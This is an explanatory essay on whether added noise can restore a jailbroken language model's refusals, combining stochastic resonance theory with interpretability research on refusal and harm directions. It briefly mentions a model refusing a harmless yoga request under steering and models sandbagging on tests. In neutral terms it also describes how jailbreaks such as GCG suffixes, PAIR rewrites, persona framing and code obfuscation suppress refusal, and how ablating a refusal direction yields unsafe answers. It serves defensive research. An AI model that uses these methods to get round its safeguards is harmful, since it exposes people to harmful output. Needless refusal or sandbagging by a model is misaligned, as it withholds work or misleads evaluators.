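# Can added noise restore a language model's refusal of a jailbroken request? Stochastic resonance and the evidence

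## How language models refuse, and where noise can be added

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse some requests. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a large body of writing, and at that stage it will continue harmful text, such as a ransom note, as fluently as any other. Further training on example answers and human ratings then makes harmful output much rarer. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, warns that attackers can target this later training and bring the harmful capabilities back. A jailbreak does this with a prompt worded so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

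A bookshop's chatbot, for example, might be trained never to give away the ending of a novel. It might refuse when a customer asks outright who the murderer is, but answer when another customer puts the same question in a longer message that appears to have a different purpose. Perhaps nothing inside the model marked the longer message as a request for the ending, or perhaps something did, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

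Some detectors studied in physics and biology miss a weak signal in quiet conditions but pick it up when random noise is added. This effect, called stochastic resonance, occurs only under particular conditions. If a jailbroken model still weakly represents the harm in a request, could added noise restore its refusal? Noise can be added at several quite different places in the system, and distinguishing them requires a short description of how the model works.

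### From a prompt to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table converts each token into its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

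$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i' = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream of the token at position $i$ as it enters the layer, and $x_i'$ is the same stream as it leaves. The attention step brings in information from that token and the ones before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step transforms that token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. The model's activations are the numbers it computes along the way for each token at each layer.

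A refusal is just a reply that starts with something like an apology, and no component in this chain is dedicated to producing one. Much of the outcome depends on the first few tokens. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, point out that a reply that opens by accepting a harmful request typically continues into the harmful content, while one that opens by declining usually goes on to explain why.

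Chat software surrounds the user's message with fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. At the markers after the message, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply, so Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal there.

What they looked for was a direction. Suppose activations had only two entries, and that harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) while harmless prompts averaged (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (4, 0), so the two groups differ in the first entry and not at all in the second. A new prompt with the activation (3, 7) extends 3 units along that direction, midway between the groups, and the 7 has no bearing on the matter. That single number is the projection. In a real model, with thousands of entries, the recipe is the same:

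$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{projection of } x = \hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\mu$ stands for an average activation and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ rescaled to length one. Differences of topic and phrasing among the prompts mostly cancel in the averages. Whatever differs systematically between the two sets survives, and that may include things other than harm if the researcher chose the sets carelessly.

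### One direction, with amendments

Arditi and colleagues applied the recipe to 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, set during training). For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and every marker position after the instruction, which produced one candidate vector per layer and position. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to choose the candidate that best stopped refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible.

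To remove the direction, the researchers subtracted from every activation its component along that direction, $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, at all layers and token positions. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions before this change, but afterwards refusals fell sharply and unsafe answers appeared. The researchers also did the reverse, adding $r$ at the one layer it came from. This is an example of steering, which means adding a chosen, fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The models then began to refuse harmless instructions, of which the researchers tested 100. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

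This evidence is causal, and it made refusal look surprisingly simple, but the researchers selected the vector for having exactly these effects. Arditi and colleagues call the result an existence proof and acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent something like harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since distinguished a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction from the refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt.

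Refusal also involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each cone is built from mutually perpendicular directions, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights strengthens refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Many of these directions differed substantially, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 perpendicular).

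Yet Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts rose, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. This simplifies the noise question, because one number, the strength of the push towards refusal, captures much of the behaviour, even if the underlying geometry is more complex. But a push that restores refusal on a jailbroken prompt is also liable to cause refusals of harmless prompts.

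### Two broad kinds of jailbreak

Jailbreaks include token-level and semantic attacks. In a token-level attack, a program searches over tokens, changing or inserting them until the model stops refusing. The best-known method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), produces a suffix that looks like gibberish to a human reader. A semantic attack relies on the meaning of a fluent message, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls semantic attacks "prompt-level" attacks.

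Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, define a jailbreak as semantic if its perplexity is in the range of ordinary text and removing any short run of tokens would not make it fail. Perplexity measures how improbable a string is under a language model. About 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000, far outside the range of normal prose, so a simple filter can catch many of them. GCG strings are also brittle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in such a suffix could push the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, below 1%. A semantic jailbreak has no comparable weak spot because its framing runs through the whole message.

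The line between token-level and prompt-level attacks is not always clear. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. Pratap and colleagues group PAIR with the token-level attacks, but *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) treats it as prompt-level. The prompt-level label fits better, because PAIR's prompts are readable text that stays close in meaning to the original request. The label matters when results for "token-level" attacks include both kinds.

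Arditi and colleagues examined what a token-level suffix does inside a model by running 128 harmful instructions through Qwen 1.8B Chat unaltered, with one effective suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strongly active under the random suffix but dropped to roughly the level of harmless instructions under the effective one. With the effective suffix, eight attention heads (subunits of the attention step) that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their weight from the instruction to the suffix. The experiment covered one suffix and one very small model, so it shows only a possible mechanism. It does show that refusal can be suppressed while the text of the harmful instruction remains intact, and that appending random text was not enough to suppress it.

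### Five places for randomness

The earliest place to add noise is the prompt text. Robey and colleagues insert random characters, swap characters for random ones, or overwrite a contiguous patch, and they set the amount of noise as a percentage of the characters in the prompt. They run several altered copies and take a majority vote on whether the replies amount to a jailbreak. Changing a character can turn one token into a different token, or into several, so even a small amount of noise changes the model's input abruptly rather than gradually. The noise alters the harmful request as well as whatever disguises it. Enough of it makes ordinary requests unintelligible to the model, so semantic smoothing replaces character noise with paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites that keep the meaning.

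Noise can be adjusted more finely when it is added to token embeddings than when it changes the tokens themselves. The defence adds a random number to each entry of each embedding vector before the first layer. Hase and colleagues do this only to the user's part of the prompt, drawing the numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma, which is the noise level. They also tried noise that changes only an embedding's length, on the theory that a vector's direction holds most of the meaning. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across ten noisy copies of the prompt, then finishes the reply from the clean prompt.

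Noise added to the activations enters deeper in the network, after the model has begun to combine the tokens. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can detect such tampering, and it offers a clear procedure to follow. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the outputs of the attention and MLP steps at every layer, for the tokens of a chosen sentence. The paper notes that this noise, unlike a steering vector, favours no direction.

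A little arithmetic shows what that costs. Independent noise of level sigma in every entry of a vector shifts the projection on any one direction by a random amount whose standard deviation is also sigma. The vector as a whole moves by about sigma times the square root of the number of entries, which for 4,096 entries is 64 times as far. Nearly all of the disturbance therefore lands on things other than refusal. (This holds at the point where the noise enters. Later layers are nonlinear and can turn an even-handed disturbance into a lopsided one.)

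The effect of a given sigma also differs between models. In Fornasiere and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered simple comprehension questions almost perfectly up to a sigma of 0.010, and Qwen3-32B did so up to 0.22.

Adding noise to the weights changes the model rather than the prompt. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the parameters of models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. They stopped at a standard deviation of 0.01, beyond which the models became incoherent. Each draw of noise affects every token of every prompt until the original weights are restored, so it in effect creates a slightly different model with its own pattern of refusals. Weight noise can also make a model less safe. The experiments in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of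 aligned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, in random directions, and safety held for small moves but collapsed abruptly for larger ones.

The last place noise can be added is the choice of output tokens. Most chat systems divide the logits by a setting called temperature, convert them to probabilities, and draw the next token at random from those probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. This sampling is mathematically the same as multiplying random numbers from a particular distribution by the temperature, adding them to the original logits, and picking the token with the largest result. It doesn't change how the model processes the prompt, but if an unlikely first token is picked, the model generates the rest of the reply from text that includes it.

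Random sampling alone can change whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, an automated judge's verdict varied between refusal, partial answer and full compliance. Some verdicts changed even at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, but this may not mean that noise strengthens refusal. Larsen suspects that the replies at that temperature may have been too incoherent to count as answers.

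## What stochastic resonance requires

Stochastic resonance requires a signal that a system already carries but fails to act on. Moderate noise should make the system act on that signal more reliably, while heavy noise should obscure it. Noise can also lower the number of harmful answers by making every answer worse, as Larsen suspected had happened at the highest temperature, so a drop in harmful answers is not enough to show stochastic resonance.

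### From ice ages to single decisions

The physicist Roberto Benzi introduced the term in 1980 to explain the rhythm of the ice ages. Slow, regular changes in the Earth's orbit alter the sunlight that reaches the planet, but too little to shift the climate into or out of a glacial state. Benzi and his collaborators proposed that random fluctuations in the climate cause these shifts. The orbit makes a shift more likely at some times than at others, so over many cycles the timing of the shifts roughly matches the orbital cycle. Researchers still dispute whether this explains the ice ages, as McDonnell and Abbott note in *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* (2009), but experimenters have since found the effect in lasers, electronic circuits and the touch-sensitive cells of crayfish.

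*Stochastic resonance in Schmitt trigger and its application towards weak signal detection* (2025) describes what happens when an input signal is too weak by itself to flip a Schmitt trigger, a circuit with two output states. With little noise, the output hardly ever flips. With more noise, it flips at close to the signal's frequency, and with too much, the flips follow the noise. A graph of output quality against noise level therefore rises to a peak and then falls, like the graph of an ordinary resonance but with noise instead of frequency on the horizontal axis.

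McDonnell and Abbott define stochastic resonance broadly, as any case in which noise improves a nonlinear system's output signal. They add that the effect depends on some of the system's parameters being "suboptimal". Nonlinearity and suboptimal parameters both matter for refusal.

The first requirement is nonlinearity. For example, a system might output the signal plus zero-mean noise, with outputs averaging 0.6 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The noise leaves the gap between the averages unchanged but spreads the outputs around each one, so more noise always makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Projecting an activation onto a direction is a linear measurement of this kind, so adding noise to a layer's activations can't make a weak harm signal clearer in that layer's projections. If noise helps at all, it helps later, where the model turns graded values into a choice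 between refusing and answering.

Tougaard (2002), in *Signal detection theory, detectability and stochastic resonance effects*, found the same pattern in simulated neurons that add up their input and fire a spike when the total gets high enough. At the adding stage, the detectability of the signal fell steadily as the input noise rose, at every signal strength. The apparent improvement came entirely from the step that generates the spike. Stochastic resonance can only make better use of information that is still present but that a crude decision rule was discarding.

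That is also why the system has to be suboptimal. The best possible detector compares how probable the observed data would be with the signal present and with it absent. *Interplay between Detection Strategies and Stochastic Resonance Properties* (2015) notes that adding noise cannot improve this procedure. Engineers often can't use it, for instance because a recording is too long to analyse that way, and noise can improve the cruder detectors they use instead. A language model that internally represents the harm in a request and answers anyway would be a crude detector in this sense, at least on that request.

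Unlike the ice ages, a jailbreak prompt arrives once and does not recur in a cycle. For about fifteen years, nearly all research on stochastic resonance used periodic signals. Timing matters in a system such as the climate because the system stays in one state until something pushes it out. A simple threshold only compares its present input with a fixed level, so it has no rhythm of its own for a signal to match. Some physicists have objected that "resonance" is the wrong word in this case. McDonnell and Abbott concede the technical point but keep the word because people are interested in the benefit from noise.

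Kosko and Mitaim's *Stochastic resonance in noisy threshold neurons* (2003) gives a good visual example. They converted a greyscale photograph of a baboon to pure black and white by comparing each pixel with a threshold, and got a faint image. Adding a little random noise to each pixel before this comparison made the baboon's features sharper, but adding more made the picture worse. Each pixel is a single yes-or-no decision and involves no periodic signal.

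### A threshold detector, worked through

Suppose, then, that a model refuses whenever an internal harm signal exceeds 1. A harmless request produces a signal of 0. A plain harmful request produces 1.4, so the model refuses it, but a jailbreak lowers the signal to 0.6 and the model complies. (The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.) Now add Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to the signal before the comparison. The jailbroken request triggers a refusal if the noise exceeds 0.4, and the harmless one if the noise exceeds 1:

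$$\text{hit rate} = Q\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = Q\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random variable exceeds $z$. The hit rate is the share of jailbroken harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
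|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0% | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.6% | 0.15 |
| 0.68 | 28% | 7% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 34% | 16% | 0.19 |
| 2 | 42% | 31% | 0.11 |

The last column, the difference between the two rates, measures what the noise achieves beyond indiscriminate refusal. A model that refused 7% of all requests at random would score 7% on both rates, so its difference would be zero. As the noise increases, the difference rises from near zero to a peak of about 0.21, then falls. The hit rate keeps climbing towards 50%, so an experimenter who counted only failed jailbreaks would wrongly conclude that $\sigma = 2$ is a better defence than $\sigma = 0.68$.

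To locate the peak exactly, write $a$ for the distance from the jailbroken signal to the threshold (0.4) and $b$ for the distance from the harmless signal (1). Differentiating the difference between the two rates gives

$$\frac{d}{d\sigma}\left[Q\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)-Q\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2\pi}}\left[a\,e^{-a^2/2\sigma^2} - b\,e^{-b^2/2\sigma^2}\right]$$

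The first term in the brackets is the rate at which extra noise carries jailbroken requests over the threshold, and the second is the rate for harmless ones. While the noise is weak, the first is far larger, because jailbroken requests have less far to go. The peak comes where the two are equal. Taking logarithms there gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{b^2-a^2}{2\ln(b/a)} = \frac{1-0.16}{2\ln 2.5} \approx 0.458, \qquad \sigma \approx 0.68$$

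The benefit of noise depends heavily on how much signal the jailbreak leaves. If the surviving signal were 0.9, the best noise level would produce a difference of 0.40. With a signal of 0.3, the difference would be only 0.09, and with no surviving signal, no noise level would produce a difference. The difference from a single draw of noise is always below 0.5, because symmetric noise lifts a subthreshold signal over the threshold less than half the time. In experiments on touch, some added noise helps people feel a faint stimulus, but the gain is also limited. In *A model for stochastic resonance-type behavior in sensory perception*, Gong, Matthews and Qian (2002) used a model from signal detection theory to reproduce both this improvement and the decline as more noise is added. The model's upper limit on the improvement agreed with the measurements.

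The noise pushes signals down as often as up, so it can also make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, which the table doesn't show. At $\sigma = 0.68$, the model would answer the plain harmful request (signal 1.4) 28% of the time, though it always refused that request without noise.

The optimum also shifts if harmful requests are rare. Patel and Kosko (2009), in *Error-probability noise benefits in threshold neural signal detection*, derived the noise level that minimises the total number of wrong decisions:

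$$\sigma^2 = \frac{b^2-a^2}{2\left[\ln(b/a)+\ln(p_0/p_1)\right]}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of inputs without and with the signal. With equal shares this is the formula above. They checked it on a detector with a threshold of 1.5 and signals of 0 and 1, for which it gives 0.954, and a simulation of a million runs peaked at that value.

Now suppose that only 100 of 10,000 requests are jailbroken harmful ones. The best noise level drops from 0.68 to 0.28, where the model would catch about 7 of the 100 and wrongly refuse one or two of the other 9,900. Noise therefore does little to reduce total errors, which fall only from 100 to about 94. Staying at 0.68 would catch 28 jailbreaks but cause about 690 wrongful refusals. The formula counts a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, but which noise level is preferable depends on how much worse a harmful answer is.

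### Why noise is second best

The noise only compensates for a threshold that is in the wrong place. If the threshold is moved from 1 to 0.5, the model refuses every jailbroken request, with a signal of 0.6, and no harmless request, with a signal of 0, without any noise. Adding a constant 0.5 to every signal has the same effect. Kay, Michels and colleagues proved in *Reducing probability of decision error using stochastic resonance* (2006) that, in general, adding random noise to a fixed detector's input can't reduce decision errors more than adding the best constant does. In a language model, steering adds such a constant.

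Tougaard argued on similar grounds that using noise to improve detection is suboptimal. McDonnell and Abbott accept the mathematics but think people have drawn too strong a conclusion from it. The ideal detector may be impossible to build, and noise is often present anyway, so it may make sense for a designer to choose the other settings with the noise in mind. For refusal, the case for noise depends on whether anyone can adjust the threshold directly. A developer who knows which internal signal to shift, and by how much, has little reason to prefer noise. Noise is attractive mainly to someone who suspects that a harm signal survives but can't find it.

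The example also overstates the benefit of noise, because it gives every jailbroken request a signal of exactly 0.6 and every harmless one a signal of exactly 0. Real requests would vary. Suppose the signals in each group have a Gaussian spread with standard deviation $\tau$. The variances of independent variations add, so the total standard deviation, which should equal 0.68, is now $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the model already refuses 21% of jailbroken requests and 2% of harmless ones without added noise. The best added noise, at $\sigma \approx 0.46$, raises the difference between these rates only from 0.19 to 0.21, while moving the threshold to 0.3 would raise it to 0.45. If $\tau$ is above 0.68, any added noise reduces the difference.

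A gradual readout has the same effect. McDonnell and Abbott correctly point out that stochastic resonance does not require a hard threshold, but a readout whose probability of refusal rises smoothly with the signal behaves like a hard threshold with some noise already added. The smoother the curve, the less extra noise can help. Random sampling of output tokens is one source of this built-in noise.

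### Drawing more than once

A single noisy decision is a weak detector even at the best noise level. Repetition changes this considerably. At $\sigma = 0.4$, one draw catches 16% of the jailbroken requests and wrongly refuses 0.6% of the harmless ones. Now run the same request 20 times with fresh noise and refuse if any of the runs crosses the threshold:

$$1-(1-0.159)^{20} \approx 97\%, \qquad 1-(1-0.0062)^{20} \approx 12\%$$

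The difference rises from 0.15 to 0.85. The signal is the same in all 20 runs, whereas the noise is different each time, so a small advantage per run accumulates. False alarms also accumulate, and with 100 runs under the same rule the model would refuse 46% of harmless requests. If the model instead refuses only when at least two of the 20 runs cross the threshold, it still refuses 85% of the jailbroken requests but only 0.7% of the harmless ones.

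Majority voting fails here because symmetric noise carries a subthreshold signal over the threshold on fewer than half the draws, so the majority nearly always matches the decision the model would have made without noise. In the example, a majority of 20 draws would refuse the jailbroken request less than once in 10,000 attempts. Robey and colleagues' SmoothLLM takes a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt. When such a vote restores refusals, the alterations must have moved the typical copy across the threshold, which symmetric noise around a subthreshold signal cannot do.

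The draws also have to be independent. Twenty runs with the same random numbers, or with a single set of weight noise, amount to one run.

Running one detector 20 times is equivalent to running 20 identical detectors side by side, and such arrays have their own kind of stochastic resonance. Stocks discovered it in 1999 and called it suprathreshold stochastic resonance, because it does not depend on the signal lying below the threshold. *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance* (McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott, 2007) analyses an array of $N$ detectors that share an input and a threshold but each receive separate noise. The output is the number of detectors that trip. Without noise, they all trip together or not at all, so an array of any size conveys at most one bit. With noise, the count rises gradually as the signal gets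 stronger, and a large array can convey at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N - 0.4$ bits, or 4.6 bits for 1,024 detectors.

Refusal mostly still requires a subthreshold signal, even with an array, because the extra bits describe how strong the signal is and refusal is a yes-or-no decision. If harmful and harmless requests already fell cleanly on opposite sides of the threshold, the noiseless array would supply the one bit required. When the two groups overlap, noise can help somewhat. Patel and Kosko simulated a detector that took 36 independent readings of an overlapping signal and passed each one to an array of threshold units. Noise improved its accuracy when the arrays had several units each, but not when they had only one. In either case, something has to count the units that trip. A defence that runs many noisy copies of a prompt can count them, but a model that makes a single pass may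 have no equivalent.

### What the theorems guarantee

The worked example used Gaussian noise and convenient numbers, but the result is much more general. Kosko and Mitaim consider a detector with threshold $\theta$ whose input is either $+A$ or $-A$, both below the threshold. They measure performance by mutual information, the number of bits that the output reveals about the input. Their forbidden interval theorem concerns $\mu$, the average value of the noise:

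$$\text{noise helps if } \mu \notin (\theta - A,\ \theta + A)$$

The proof starts with noise shrinking towards its average value. If that average lies outside the interval, both inputs end up on the same side of the threshold, so the output is the same for either input and the mutual information falls to zero. With more noise, the output depends to some degree on the input, so the information must rise at some point as the noise increases. The theorem covers every noise distribution with finite variance, as well as a broad family with infinite variance, which produces occasional enormous spikes.

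Kosko and Mitaim published the converse a year later in *Robust stochastic resonance for simple threshold neurons* (2004). If the average lies inside the interval, it alone lifts the stronger input over the threshold and leaves the weaker one below. Transmission is then perfect as the noise vanishes, and more noise can only make it worse.

For signals of 0 and 0.6 and a threshold of 1, the forbidden interval runs from 0.4 to 1. Only constants in this interval would separate the two cases if added to the signals without noise. Zero-mean noise can help because its mean lies outside the interval. Noise with a mean of 0.5 would also improve refusals, but only by shifting the signal upward on average, and its randomness would contribute nothing. This distinction matters for language models because their later layers can turn zero-mean noise into such a shift.

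Kosko, Lee and colleagues describe such theorems as a screening device in *Applications of Forbidden Interval Theorems in Stochastic Resonance*. It would be a mistake to rely on them for more than that, because the gain in information they guarantee may be tiny. Patel and Kosko show that when the measure is the number of wrong decisions, an average outside the interval is necessary for a benefit but not sufficient.

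Patel and Kosko also separate two patterns that are easy to confuse in experimental data. In "total" stochastic resonance, performance improves as soon as any noise is added. In "partial" stochastic resonance, it improves only over some range of noise levels that begins above zero. In one of their examples, which has an optimal threshold, accuracy first falls and then rises over a range of noise levels around 2.85, but it never gets back above the noiseless level. An experimenter who started with some noise already present and increased it would see an improvement, even though there was no reason to add noise in the first place.

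The type of noise matters as well as the amount. If the noise in the running example is spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of Gaussian, it exceeds 0.4 in 30% of draws and never exceeds 1. The model then refuses 30% of jailbroken requests and no harmless ones. With twenty draws under the any-run rule, it would refuse 99.9% of jailbroken requests and still no harmless ones. Gaussian noise does worse because its rare large values push harmless requests over the threshold.

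*Theory of the Stochastic Resonance Effect in Signal Detection* (Chen, Varshney and colleagues, 2007) derives the best possible noise to add to the input of a detector that cannot be altered, provided that false alarms do not increase. The best noise is a random choice between at most two fixed values. Adding any one value to the input produces one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and choosing among values at random produces a weighted average of their pairs. Two values are always enough to reach the highest hit rate that the limit on false alarms allows.

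Their example is a detector that reports only whether a reading is above zero. Background readings cluster around −3 and +3, and the signal adds 1 to each, which seldom changes its sign. The detector therefore responds to 51% of signals and 50% of blanks. The best noise adds either about 2.5 or about −3.5, and each shift brings one of the clusters close to zero, where adding 1 often changes the sign. This raises the hit rate by 18.1 percentage points without increasing false alarms. The best Gaussian noise raises it by 6.9 points, the least of the four types they compared.

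This is a problem for the noise methods described earlier, which mostly use Gaussian noise. Changing the distribution wouldn't help much. Projecting a noisy activation onto a direction sums thousands of independent noise entries, and such a sum is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual entries, unless a few entries dominate the direction. To benefit from bounded or two-valued noise, a defender would have to add it along the harm direction itself, and a defender who knew that direction could add a constant instead.

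Chen and colleagues' limit on false alarms also makes the comparison between detectors fair. *Rejection Properties of Stochastic-Resonance-Based Detectors of Weak Harmonic Signals* argues that detectors can be compared only at the same false-alarm rate. At equal rates, detectors that use stochastic resonance do not outperform the matched filter, the standard method for detecting a signal of known shape.

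### Four conditions for refusal

For stochastic resonance to restore a jailbroken model's refusal, the following would all have to be true.

1. **A subthreshold harm signal survives the jailbreak.** Some internal quantity must be higher for jailbroken harmful requests than for harmless ones, yet too low to cause a refusal. If the jailbreak reduces it to the harmless level, noise affects both groups alike.

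2. **A fixed, threshold-like readout turns that signal into refusal.** The rule has to be steep enough that the model isn't already getting the benefit of built-in randomness, and it has to stay the same when the noise is added. If the noise works by damaging whatever was holding refusal down, refusals may well return, but by a different mechanism.

3. **There is a noise level that helps before it harms.** Separation between harmful and harmless requests must rise above its noiseless value at some moderate $\sigma$ and fall again at higher ones, and the model must still be able to do its ordinary work at the helpful level. Testing this takes several noise levels, with zero among them.

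4. **Harmful and harmless requests become easier to separate.** The hit rate has to rise by more than the false-alarm rate, under the same noise and the same rule for combining draws. Without harmless requests in the test, a model that has become better at recognising harm looks just like one that refuses more of everything.

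## Does recognition of harm survive a jailbreak?

The first condition is that a harm signal survives the jailbreak. Researchers often describe such a signal as the model "recognising" harm, but they use the word for findings of very different strength.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A stronger finding is that the model uses this signal of harm, so removing it makes refusal less likely. For stochastic resonance to restore refusal, strengthening the signal must also make the model refuse a jailbroken request. It may not if the jailbreak stops the signal from triggering refusal, just as a more sensitive smoke sensor won't sound an alarm if the wire to the bell has been cut.

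Harmfulness is easy to read from a model's internal state. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, small probes identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy before the model generated a word, and the signal was present even when the model went on to comply. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues reached similar accuracy on plain requests from about the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B onwards. They warn that this accuracy doesn't show that the model relies on the distinction when it refuses.

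### Harm and refusal at different positions

Zhao and colleagues noticed that a model may stop refusing a harmful prompt when they delete the chat markers after the user's message, which suggested that the refusal forms at those markers. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

The comparison used two reference clusters of activations at both the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it answered. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model wrongly answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse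 or answer. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering can't show that the two directions do different things. The researchers therefore used a "reply inversion" test. They appended a question to each instruction asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that recognizing harm would lead to an agreeable answer instead of a refusal.

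For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence because the answer was already "No". The test with a harmful request is more informative because the model initially answered "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No", as did subtracting the harmfulness direction. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have reinforced "Certainly".

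In an online discussion of the work, one reader objected that the meaning of "refusal" had shifted. In the other experiments, a refusal was a reply containing a phrase such as "Sorry". In this one it was the answer "No", which answers the question instead of declining to answer it. The reader's point was that the refusal direction had therefore not produced a refusal, and may not control refusal. The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers, and replied that they call it the "refusal direction" because it elicits words of refusal suited to the context. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they would expect the model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

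The objection weakens the evidence about the refusal direction more than the evidence about the harmfulness direction. It leaves open whether the refusal direction carries a decision to decline or just a preference for negative words. But however refusal is defined, the switch from "No" to "Certainly" shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's answer to a direct question about harm.

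Whether the model also uses a harm signal to refuse is a separate matter, and the best evidence comes from Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers found the features that mattered most for refusing each of seven categories of harm in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They labelled features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. (This sorts features by where they occur and not by what they represent, so the labels are approximate.)

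Forcing the harm features to strongly negative values reduced the refusal features at the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. It also sharply reduced the probability that the reply would open with "I", as refusals typically do. Doing the same to a random set of features a hundred times as large reduced the refusal features by 5% and 19%. On plain harmful requests, the harm signal can therefore be detected and contributes to refusal.

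### What jailbreaks do to the signal

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. They used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard classified 75% of prompts correctly in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal also hardly changed after the researchers retrained a model to accept harmful instructions.

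Recognition of harm appears to survive only some types of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured projections onto the harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B for three types of successful jailbreak and found a different pattern for each. With persona framing, in which the prompt assigns the model a character, the harm projection stayed high and the refusal projection was low. With semantic rewriting (the PAIR method), the harm projection was even lower than for harmless prompts, yet the refusal direction was active. With code obfuscation, which disguises the request as a programming task, both projections were low, and the prompts were hard to distinguish from harmless ones.

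These measurements come from layer 27 of 32, where the two directions are most distinct. At layer 12 they overlap heavily, so an attack can hardly move one without the other. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are less clear. Code obfuscation again looked harmless, but Chua and colleagues describe PAIR's harm projection as moderate to high in one passage and negative in another.

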